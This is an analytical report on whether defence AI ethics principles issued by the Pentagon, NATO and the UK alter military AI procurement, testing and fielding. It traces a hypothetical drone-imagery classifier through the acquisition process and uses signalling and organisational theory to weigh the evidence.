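# Do published defence AI ethics principles change procurement and deployment in practice?

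## What did defence ministries publish, and how does a military AI system get bought and fielded?

Defence AI ethics principles are short public statements of how a defence ministry or an alliance intends to develop, buy and use artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) adopted five principles in February 2020. NATO agreed six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in June 2022. Other allies have their own. For example, the Australian Department of Defence promises AI that is explainable, reliable and secure, among other things, on its *Artificial intelligence* page.

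Since the first list of principles came out, people have disagreed about whether such lists change anything. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Department of Defense Adopts AI Ethical Principles* (2020), told its clients that the principles were "likely to materially alter" how the Pentagon buys AI. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) disagreed, calling the text hazy and its first principle "open to numerous interpretations". In Federal News Network's *Challenges of DoD's Ethical Principles for AI*, Paul Lewis, an ethics director at the arms maker BAE Systems, thought the Pentagon was serious but still wanted someone to define "appropriate" and "unintended bias". Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October 2026 audit in which officials said that AI projects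 do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

A principle has an effect only if it changes some document or decision between the first request for a system and its last day in use. Both the exact wording of the principles and the steps of a purchase therefore matter.

### The three texts

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the US principles on 21 February 2020, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, an outside committee that had consulted for 15 months. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* has the official wording, which comes down to this:

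- Responsible: staff will "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".
- Traceable: the relevant people will understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation will be open to audit.
- Reliable: each system will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within those uses throughout its life.
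- Governable: people will be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves.

On the last principle, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), said in the Alva Review-Courier's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" AI systems. Software that scans aerial imagery for targets, for example, would need a working off switch and a person with the authority to use it.

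In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles in a US Department of Defense memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021). Her memo is the more practical document. It uses "responsible AI" to mean the policies and offices that put the principles into effect, and it lists requirements, acquisition and testing among the places to apply them. A new working council had 120 days to report on how to bring responsible AI into acquisition.

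NATO's defence ministers agreed their principles on 21 October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021). Only a summary of the strategy is public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out. The summary lists lawfulness first and then follows the American list closely, in places almost word for word. Under "explainability and traceability", an ally that brought imagery software to a joint headquarters would need to be able to show how the software had been verified and validated. NATO calls the principles a "baseline" for allies, some of which already had their own. It kept all six when it revised the strategy in 2024.

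The UK Ministry of Defence published its principles on 15 June 2022 as an annex to its policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, helped write them. According to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the work took 18 months, involved more than 100 stakeholders, and led to an ethics panel that can only advise. The British principles are longer than the others and more concrete in places. Under "responsibility", for example, a system must have a clear owner of its risks before it is deployed. The ministry followed with internal requirements in *JSP 936 Part 1* in November 2024.

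| | US, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | UK, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Memo from the Secretary of Defense | Strategy agreed by ministers, public only in summary | Policy paper |
| Principles | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | Human-centricity; responsibility; understanding; bias and harm mitigation; reliability |
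| Bias | "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Proactive steps" to minimise it, including in data sets | Duty to mitigate unexpected or unintended "biases or harms" |
| Human control | Judgement and care by staff; no mention of "control" | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" |
| Off switch | Yes | Yes | No express wording |

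The US and NATO texts commit only to making an effort to address bias. The explanation under the British principle also commits the ministry to a result, ensuring that its systems do not produce "unfair bias or discrimination". The texts also differ on what counts as bias. The NATO summary singles out bias based on personal traits such as gender and ethnicity, which has little bearing on software that analyses images of trucks. The American phrase "unintended bias" is broad enough to cover a skewed set of truck photographs.

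The British wording on human control is the strongest, though it is less strict than it sounds. The same policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but explains that this can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. Its example is a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. The British text is also the only one of the three to mention the people being attacked. It includes "targets of military action" among the humans the ministry undertakes to treat with respect.

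All three rely heavily on the word "appropriate". Someone later in the process has to decide what is appropriate, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone makes that decision.

### Laws, directives, guidance and principles

None of the three texts is a law or replaces one. NATO and the UK both state that their principles do not "affect or supersede" existing obligations, and the Pentagon says its principles build on the Constitution, the law of war and other existing rules.

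In the United States, Congress passes statutes, and the Pentagon cannot waive them on its own authority. Section 238 of the 2019 defence act, as Morrison Foerster noted, required the Pentagon to develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" on AI, but it did not require the department to adopt these five principles or keep them.

Regulations rank below statutes and can bind companies and the public as well as officials. The Pentagon's internal rules rank below regulations, and the US Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sorts them by type. Directives set policy and assign responsibilities. Except for the charters of offices, they are limited to 12 pages and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can approve them. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, matters most for AI. Instructions set policy in a narrower field and may add general procedures, while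 manuals contain the detailed procedures. All three types bind the armed services and defence agencies.

Guidance, such as a handbook or toolkit, advises people without binding them. For example, the US Air Force has a guidebook for buying AI. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a naval engineering officer, considers it the most structured help available in any of the services, but reports that program offices adopt it inconsistently because it is not a binding instruction.

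A principle states a general aim and leaves the details open. It has no fixed rank among these documents, and its force depends on which one contains it. Congress could put the sentence about bias into a statute, and an official could put it into a speech. Esper put it into a Secretary's memo. Under the 2026 rules, such a memo may establish policy for the whole department, but it is not an "issuance" and does not go through the coordination and legal review that a directive does, so it can be written and replaced quickly. Secretary Pete Hegseth used another memo in January 2026 to give "responsible AI" a different meaning.

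The 2026 rules also require any direction to the public to appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of binding federal rules. A policy memo therefore directs Pentagon staff, not its suppliers. A supplier has to comply with the principles only if they are written into a regulation or its contract.

Britain has a broadly similar hierarchy of rules. Acts of Parliament are at the top, followed by ministry directives such as JSP 936, which bind people inside the department, and then policy papers, which state what the government intends. NATO differs because its members mostly buy their own equipment under their own laws. Ministers made a political commitment in 2021, and each government has to turn it into domestic rules.

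### Two kinds of contract

Most US defence purchases use a standard contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a government-wide rulebook that prescribes how officials run competitions, set prices and word many of the clauses. If the rule-writers add a mandatory clause, it appears in every contract of the relevant type, whether or not the contracting officer cares about the subject.

An other transaction agreement is a legally binding deal outside that system. The Pentagon may use such agreements to attract companies that would otherwise not do defence work, according to GAO (2025), the audit office that works for Congress. They cover research, prototypes and follow-on production of successful prototypes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), prototype deals above $500 million need a written finding that the work is "essential to meet critical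 national security objectives". The number of other transaction actions (awards and changes to them) rose from 496 in fiscal 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal 2022. More have probably followed. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes executive orders and Pentagon directives that call for wider use, and GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* quotes a memo that makes them a default way of buying software.

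According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, officials are free to include, amend or exclude terms, and this is the important feature for ethics principles. An agreements officer who wants a clause on bias testing can propose one without waiting for a regulation to change. But an officer who has never heard of the principles can sign a deal that omits them, and a supplier with a strong bargaining position can negotiate them out. Outside checks are weaker too. A company that loses a standard competition can protest to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims that officials broke the rules, while the routes for challenging other transactions are narrower and less settled.

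### One classifier, from requirement to monitoring

Suppose a US Army intelligence unit receives more drone footage than its analysts can watch. It wants software that draws a box around each vehicle, labels it as a car, a truck or a tank, and queues it for an analyst to review. Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project since 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video in a similar way, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

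No single office would take the classifier through the whole process. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC in 2022, writes the department's policy and guidance on responsible AI. According to GAO, the services and agencies then find their own staff and money to carry it out.

The first document is the requirement, where the unit and its headquarters write down what they need. "Help analysts find vehicles faster" is too vague to test. To meet the reliable principle, the requirement would have to specify which vehicles, in what terrain and weather, from what altitude, and how many misses and false alarms the unit can accept. A principle is easiest to include at this stage, because everything later refers back to the requirement, but it may be left out. GAO asked ten defence organisations about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven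 Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases the respondent said no requirement matched the responsible AI tenets, the six headings of Hicks's 2021 memo. Ten selected cases out of the 378 that the Pentagon counted in February 2026 cannot establish a rate for the department, but they do show that a project can complete its requirement without including the tenets.

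The buying office then issues a solicitation, which asks companies for offers. For a standard contract this is usually a request for proposals, with a specification and the factors on which officials will score the bids. For an other transaction it is often a commercial solutions opening. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* explains that this typically describes a broad problem and invites companies to suggest approaches. To affect either kind of solicitation, an ethics principle has to change the basis for choosing a winner. If a well-documented training set earns no credit, a bidder that pays to document one only makes its offer more expensive. Leaders can write policy into the selection criteria when they want to. Courtney writes that Hegseth's January 2026 memo made suppliers' ability to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement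 criterion".

The contract then sets what the Pentagon can ask of the supplier, and traceability depends almost entirely on those terms. Morrison Foerster noted in 2020 that the principle calls for auditable methods and data, that developers regard their source code as a trade secret, and that it was unclear how the Pentagon would handle this conflict. For the classifier, the most important clauses would give the government a description of the training images (a "data card") and of the model's performance and limits (a "model card"), the right to inspect both, and notice before the supplier installs a new version. If the contract omits these clauses, an official who needs them a year later will have to negotiate for them and probably pay extra.

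Developmental tests check whether the software meets its specification, and operational tests check how it works with real analysts in realistic conditions. To affect either, a principle would have to change the test plan and the pass mark. A principle on bias, for example, would have to address a classifier trained mostly on desert footage that scores well on average but mistakes farm trucks for military ones in a snowbound village. The plan would have to require separate results by terrain and vehicle type, and someone would have to decide what gap is too large. Courtney cites a 2024 Pentagon test manual that requires the government's test images to be "independent of the contractor's training data", so that a model is not tested on images it was trained on. But each service still sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence, and the Navy would not have to accept a pass from the Air Force.

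Fielding, the decision to give the classifier to operational units, requires at least two approvals. One is permission to run on a military network, which Courtney says routinely takes three to six months or longer, and which the Army has to repeat for different settings. That review is mainly about cybersecurity, so a delay there doesn't show that anyone has considered the ethics. The other is the responsible official or commander's decision that the system is fit to use. If a principle affected that decision, the result would be a refusal, a delay or a written condition, such as "daylight imagery only". Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for certain autonomous weapons, but a tool that only queues pictures for an analyst would normally fall outside it. The British text is stricter than the American one about this stage. It states that "There must be no deployment or use without clear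 lines of responsibility", and it tells the designated duty holder not to accept a system unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to the risk.

Once the classifier is in use, the documents that matter are the unit's operating procedures and training course. "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean that an analyst must open the original image before passing a label up the chain, and must have time to do so. Staffing matters as much as the wording of these documents. A commander who halves the number of analysts because the software is fast reduces the human judgement applied to each vehicle without changing any ethics document.

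Monitoring is the last step, and it is easy to leave out because the project team has often moved on by then. An accurate model may become unreliable within months as vehicles change and enemies learn to use camouflage. Hicks's memo asked for a testing framework with "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". In practice, that requires a plan, a budget and an error rate at which someone must withdraw the software. Three of GAO's ten respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs.

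The plan also has to cover changes of purpose. If the unit starts sending the classifier's labels straight to a strike-planning team after a year, the software is the same, but the requirement and the tests were written for labels going into an analyst's queue. The American principles tie testing to "defined uses" and the British ones extend responsibility to "redeployment in new contexts", so under either set someone ought to reopen the requirement and test again. Whether that happens depends on whether a contract, an instruction or a fielding decision has assigned the job to a particular person.

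## How can a binding commitment be told from a cheap signal?

Critics of the principles point out that the Pentagon needed only one memo to adopt them and another to redefine "responsible AI". In an Associated Press story in Fortune (2020), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", since people can interpret "appropriate" in many ways. A stronger version of her worry is that a ministry with no plans to change could have published much the same text. The Pentagon wanted technology companies to work with it, so it had a reason to publish principles whether or not it planned to change anything. It set no penalty for a breach, and the wording made a breach hard to identify.

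Those who see a real commitment are mostly officials who wrote or ran the policy, along with some think-tank analysts. According to the technology site Input, General Shanahan defended the loose wording because fixed rules would soon be out of date. In the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, he predicted that whichever nation successfully implemented AI principles would lead in AI for many years. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told the Air Education and Training Command that the department publishes its AI policies while some competitors are much less open. Lamberth (2022), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, wrote that the Pentagon was "actively working" on the policies and processes that responsible AI needs.

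Their best argument is that nobody expected a list of principles to work alone. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported that officials said at the launch that much of the implementation was still ahead. The list gave officials a mandate to create offices and write instructions, and by 2022 they had a plan with goals, responsible offices and estimated timelines for each of Hicks's six tenets, according to DefenseScoop. Publication also gave outsiders a standard to apply. In 2026, GAO's auditors asked ten organisations whether their requirements matched the tenets, which was possible only because the Pentagon had published them.

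Suchman was judging a text, and the officials were mostly describing plans, so the dispute depends on what happened afterwards. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work on generative AI, similarly locates ethics washing in the gap between a company's principles and its regular practice, not in the publication of those principles.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

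Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nothing holds the sender to it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the original model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. For example, a ministry's willingness to delay a weapon for extra testing might lie between 0 and 10. If the ministry wants to look good, it cannot credibly claim a 7, because it would also claim a 7 if the truth were 5, but it may still be able to convey "more than 3".

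The more closely two parties' interests align, the more the receiver can learn from cheap talk. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when their interests are identical, and the receiver learns nothing useful when they are directly opposed. A test office and a commander both want a classifier that works in snow, so a frank conversation about its weak points helps them both. A ministry trying to recruit an engineer who dislikes weapons work has more reason to shade the truth.

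When words are not enough, a sender can use a costly signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that this works only if the signal costs more for senders who lack the quality they are signalling. In his example, an employer can see applicants' education but not whether they are worth 1 or 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive applicants 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. More productive applicants spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. Below 1, both groups would get the education, and above 2, neither would.

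An expensive gesture can be a poor signal of commitment. The Defense Innovation Board's 15 months of consultation took time and money, but an insincere department would have spent just as much of both. Giving an independent evaluator full access to test records is more informative, because it does little harm to a department that has tested properly and a great deal to one that has not.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a national leader to make a signal credible. Leaders can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or they can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that a domestic audience will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. He acknowledged that the reasoning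 that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case, which he found puzzling.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, associates tied hands with commitment and sunk costs with signalling. The distinction matters for defence ministries because their leaders change. A test range that a ministry built in 2021 is good evidence about the people who paid for it, but it does not stop their successors from leaving it idle. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise a similar problem in a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI. The standard models assume that a state's character stays fixed, but in practice officials leave or change their minds. Esper and Hicks could have been sincere about principles that a later secretary did not share.

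Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. They use the four categories from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021): tied hands, sunk costs, instalment costs and reducible costs. The sender incurs instalment costs over time, for example through continuing verification of AI systems. It incurs reducible costs at once but may partly recover them, as with investment in models that people can interpret.

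Imbrie and his co-authors list "unilateral AI policy statements" under tied hands, which would make the 2020 principles a costly signal. But by their own definition, the label fits only if breaking the principles brings a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. Voters also seem unlikely to decide an election over model documentation. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states generally avoid tying their hands because they want to stay flexible. If so, even a well-meaning ministry should be expected to use words like "appropriate".

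### Project Maven and the people the principles were for

Breaking a promise carries a penalty only if someone notices and can impose it, so it matters who the intended audience was. On the day of the launch, AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) described the principles as a measure to convince American technology giants to work with the military.

The background was Project Maven, for which Google had a contract to supply machine learning that distinguished people and objects in drone video. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company declined to renew the contract. Shanahan, who had run Maven before he led the JAIC, told reporters in 2020 that if the Pentagon had had the principles at Maven's launch and been open about its aims, "maybe we would have had a different outcome" (AFP, 2020).

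That is speculation, and it has a weakness. The employees opened their letter by saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and a promise to minimise unintended bias does not answer that objection. It might persuade someone who would accept defence work under the right conditions, and there seem to be many such people. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed US AI professionals for CSET and reported in 2020 that most felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded AI projects, and that they were more willing to work on humanitarian ones. A single survey cannot show whether the principles changed anyone's mind. But if engineers' willingness depends on the project, they need to know how the military will use their work, and they cannot learn that from five general principles.

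Maven fits either view of the principles. A department that needs recruits has a motive to publish attractive words, as the sceptics would expect, but it also has something to lose if the recruits later feel deceived. How much it can lose depends on whether they can see how their software is used and whether the Pentagon can replace them. Other companies continued Maven after Google withdrew, and the military later used it in operations. An engineer who has left the project or has no security clearance can't check much. A company can do more by writing limits into its contract and refusing to supply without them. Such limits became the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

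Other audiences have different powers. Congress can withhold money, and an ally can refuse to connect its networks to software it does not trust. Rival states have the least reason to believe an ethics policy and can do little if it is breached. Showing them test results would be more convincing but could expose weaknesses. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this conflict between transparency and security among the drawbacks of signalling. Audiences also differ in what they find credible. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs made a country look more resolute to them, but how credible they found a signal depended on their foreign policy outlook.

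### When does a department keep its promise?

The economics of law enforcement offers a simple condition. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) starts from the observation that nobody can take obedience to law for granted. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the basic arithmetic: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100. Applied to a promise, the same reasoning gives

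p × F > C − B

where p is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the penalty, C is the cost of keeping the promise and B is the benefit of keeping it. A self-interested department keeps the promise when the inequality holds.

In an example with invented numbers, separate tests of the drone classifier for desert, forest and snow would cost the programme office $500,000 and save it $300,000 in later repairs, a net cost of $200,000. If an auditor has a one-in-ten chance of noticing that the office skipped the tests, the penalty has to be worth more than $2 million to the office to change its behaviour. If the chance is one in two, the penalty has to be worth more than $400,000. If the tests would save $600,000, the office should run them even without a promise or penalty.

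Vague wording weakens the left-hand side because an inspector can examine every record and still be unable to establish a breach. Stigler notes that promises to be "creative, noble, or steadfast in crisis" are hard or impossible to enforce, so people either leave them out of contracts or enforce them only in flagrant cases. "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" is close to that kind of promise, whereas an inspector could check compliance with "Report the error rate separately for each type of terrain."

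Stigler argues that an enforcement agency needs an incentive to enforce the law well, as well as a mandate. A responsible AI office that depends on the goodwill of the programmes it reviews has a reason to overlook problems. A programme manager pays for tests out of this year's budget, while the savings may go to whoever maintains the software four years later. Keeping a promise can therefore be worthwhile for the department but not for the programme manager, who is the only person able to keep it. The condition leaves out professional pride and conscience unless B includes them, and they are probably a large part of B for many test engineers.

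### Adopting a policy and carrying on as before

The signalling models treat a ministry as a single person who is either sincere or bluffing. Sociologists have an explanation for broken promises that does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that society expects of them, because these bring legitimacy and resources. The procedures often get in the way of the work, so the organisation "decouples" the two, keeping the formal structure for show while the work follows practical needs.

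Meyer and Rowan's description of how this happens is a useful checklist for an ethics policy. Managers make goals vague or replace results with activities, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats instead of those it cures. They neglect implementation. Inspections become ceremonies, and outside overseers often go along with this by accepting credentials and categories at face value. A defence ministry would fit the pattern if it counted the staff who had taken its AI ethics course but not the systems that had changed as a result. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence people show in such arrangements is "in no way fraudulent". Staff assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and they often work hard informally to make things turn out well.

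Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures let practice diverge from policy for different reasons. Where there was no company-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge from local decisions. The Pentagon seems open to unplanned gaps of this kind, since each service finds its own staff and money for responsible AI. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue more cynically that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting everyone to understand that it is a ritual.

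A ministry can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and consider it more common and more consequential today than the gap between policy and practice. They expect it where it is hard to tell whether an activity serves its purpose, and warn that it leads to complicated internal structures, constant reform and the diversion of resources from core goals. The classifier's programme office, for example, might complete every form on bias while the software still confused farm trucks with military ones, and an auditor who checked only for completed forms would record a success.

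### A ladder of evidence

Some kinds of evidence are therefore worth much more than others. The table lists seven, roughly in order of how hard they would be for an insincere or disorganised ministry to produce, with the classifier as the example.

| Evidence | What it would look like | How it could still be empty |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The ministry publishes a principle on bias | Nobody acts on it |
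| Office | A responsible AI team has staff and a budget | The team has no say over programmes |
| Binding instruction | A rule obliges programme offices to test for bias | Nobody checks, or waivers are routine |
| Contract clause | The supplier must describe its training images and allow inspection | Officials never ask for the description |
| Test | Testers report error rates by terrain and vehicle type | Nobody has set a pass mark |
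| Changed decision | A commander refuses the software or limits it to daylight | The commander had other reasons |
| Penalty for breach | An official who skipped the tests loses the authority to approve systems | The ministry punishes one junior person and changes nothing else |

The order is not strict. A supplier with a strong bargaining position can obtain a clause that no instruction requires, and a good test team may check for bias without being told to. Penalties are also hard to interpret. One real penalty shows that F in the compliance condition is above zero, but an absence of penalties can mean either that everyone obeys the rule or that nobody enforces it.

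Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should move an open-minded observer. The observer starts with odds that the ministry is committed to its principles rather than using them as a cheap signal. For each new fact, the observer multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing that fact if the ministry is committed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the principles are a cheap signal. The numbers below are invented.

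| What the observer learns | Chance if committed | Chance if cheap | Belief that the ministry is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| The ministry publishes principles | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| It then cancels a system that it wanted, because the system failed a bias test | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| Or five years pass with no such cancellation | 70% | 98% | 44% |

Publication barely matters, because committed and uncommitted ministries would both probably publish. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1, which raises the belief that a ministry is committed from 50% to 53%. A cancellation has a ratio of 15, because few ministries would give up a system they wanted for a principle they did not take seriously. A single case raises the belief to 94%. The last row is an alternative to the cancellation, so it also starts from 53%. Five years without a cancellation lowers the belief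 to 44%, a fairly small change, because even a committed ministry might not meet a case that called for one.

The numbers are easy to dispute. Someone who thinks a committed ministry has an 80% chance of cancelling a system within five years should give the lack of cancellations much more weight, and would end up at about 19%. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes people state what they would have expected to see.

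### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because ministries classify test results, the limits they place on weapons and sometimes the existence of a programme. If the public heard of only one in five cancellations, a cancellation that did become public would be just as informative as before, but five years of silence would leave the observer's estimate at 51%, almost where it was after publication. For secret programmes, a lack of public examples is therefore very weak evidence that the principles had no effect, but it is also no reason to assume that there are hidden successes.

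Some effects of the principles would leave no record even inside the ministry, so an auditor reading contracts would miss them. A supplier might drop a design before bidding because its engineers expected problems with traceability, or an officer might never propose a use that seemed certain to fail review.

There is also no control group, because the Pentagon adopted its principles for the whole department at once. Comparing 2019 with 2023 would mix the effect of the principles with the effects of everything else that changed, including the technology, the war in Ukraine and the replacement of the JAIC by the CDAO. Comparisons with other countries are little better, since those without published principles tend to disclose the least about their practice. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, notes the same difficulty in international politics, where causal evidence is elusive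 because other influences almost always obscure the effect of a costly signal.

The hardest problem is that ministries already had to do many of the things the principles call for. The law of war already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a classifier that can't tell a farm truck from a military one makes that harder. Any competent engineer tests software before release. In such cases, B is at least as large as C in the compliance condition, so the department would do the work with or without a promise. An official can then truthfully report that a programme complies with the "reliable" principle even though the principle didn't change the programme.

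The same doubt applies to cancellations. Suppose the record shows a cancelled system but not the reason, and any ministry has a 15% chance of cancelling such a system over cost or performance. The observer should then be about 73% confident that the commitment is binding, well short of 94%. The stated reason is valuable evidence, provided officials recorded it at the time and not later for a press release.

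Details that neither the law nor ordinary engineering would have produced help show that a commitment is binding. An accuracy test is weak evidence, because the unit would have wanted accurate software anyway. A contract clause that copies the wording of the traceable principle is stronger evidence, particularly if similar contracts from before 2020 lacked it and the supplier charged extra for it. A dated memo in which an official cites the principle as the reason for refusing a system that had passed its legal review and performance tests would be stronger still.

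## Did the US principles enter contracts between 2020 and 2025?

A few offices put the principles into some contracts, mostly in loose terms. The JAIC included them in at least two solicitations, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys prototypes from commercial technology companies, turned them into worksheets for its suppliers. Elsewhere, each buying office seems to have decided for itself.

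At the launch briefing on 24 February 2020, Pentagon officials conceded that the principles were broad and somewhat vague, but committed to the "hard work" of applying them, including through new contracting language, according to Doubleday (2020), in *Pentagon to distill broad AI principles into guidance, including new contracting language*. A subgroup of the department's AI steering committee was to write procurement guidance, though the officials would not name the person in charge.

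General Shanahan promised less. He told reporters that the department was considering "non-obligatory language in contracts", which would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he added, as Nextgov reported. At the same briefing, officials said that the Pentagon would not field any system that failed to meet the principles. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a company with no obligation to keep the records that the traceable principle requires may not have them.

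A question to bidders can still matter if officials score the answers, or if they incorporate the winning proposal into the contract, which obliges the company to carry out its plan.

### The JAIC's first attempts

The first known test began within weeks, in March 2020, when the JAIC issued a request for proposals for its joint warfighting initiative. The defence news site C4ISRNET, citing a JAIC blog post, reported that the request included the new principles. On 18 May the JAIC and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced that Booz Allen Hamilton had won the resulting five-year task order (an order under an existing framework contract), worth up to $800 million.

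This work was strictly military. The company was to label and manage data, develop AI products and move them into fielded systems. The initiative it supported covered command and control, autonomous ground reconnaissance and "deliberate and dynamic targeting solutions". That the JAIC first tried the principles here, rather than on a safer subject such as office software, suggests they were not only for show.

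Nine days after the award, Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, told an online event that the centre had tried "embedding some of those AI policies, those ethics policies" in the request. He said this would have been one of the first times the Pentagon had done so. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he also described a "huge internal debate" about how to incorporate the principles practically in code. Neither news report quoted the inserted text. It could have been background, a question for bidders or a task for the winner, and only a task would have bound Booz Allen to do anything.

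Little is known about the result. The contract database HigherGov shows that six companies bid and that the government had committed $443.2 million by April 2025, just before the order expired. It also lists the order as "cost plus award fee", which means the government repays the company's costs and adds a fee based on officials' assessment of its work. Officials could have used that fee to reward good documentation or penalise weak checks for bias. There seems to be no public evidence that they did, or that the principles influenced the choice among the six bidders. The order therefore shows little more than that the principles reached a major solicitation within a month of their launch.

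The JAIC was more specific the following year, when it issued a request for proposals for DRAID, a contract vehicle through which any part of the Pentagon could hire companies to prepare data for AI. The JAIC announced in *Enabling AI Data Readiness in the Department of Defense* that every order would include a task on ethics. The contractor would have to show how its products "address or instantiate" the principles or help to reduce ethical risks. The vehicle also covered tools for finding bias in data.

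This would be a real obligation for a company that labels drone images, and it goes beyond the "non-obligatory language" of 2020. But it is lenient, because the contractor could satisfy it by describing how its product helps with ethical risks in general, and the announcement set no standard for an adequate demonstration. The announcement describes what orders would contain, so it is not evidence of what officials later accepted.

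JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* describes changes to the centre's requests for information and proposals, and a model card that staff had tried out on one project, Salus. Alka Patel, who led the centre's ethics policy, said there that many of the principles "are rooted in sound engineering practices". She meant this as encouragement, but it also suggests that the JAIC might eventually have introduced a model card without the principles. The DRAID task is better evidence of the principles' influence because it names them.

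### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) started its own effort in March 2020 and published its guidelines in November 2021. Jared Dunnmon, who worked on them, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap between stating those principles and translating them into concrete actions". DIU mostly uses other transaction agreements, so it was free to use the guidelines with its suppliers.

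The guidelines consist of worksheets for three stages: planning, development and deployment. VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* describe the main questions. Applied to the drone classifier, they come to roughly this:

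- **What is the task, and how will the team measure success?** The team has to choose a measure and a baseline. It might compare the share of trucks that the software finds with the share that analysts find unaided.
- **Who will use the system, and whom could it harm?** The answer would include the analysts, the commander who relies on them and the driver of a farm truck that the software labels as military.
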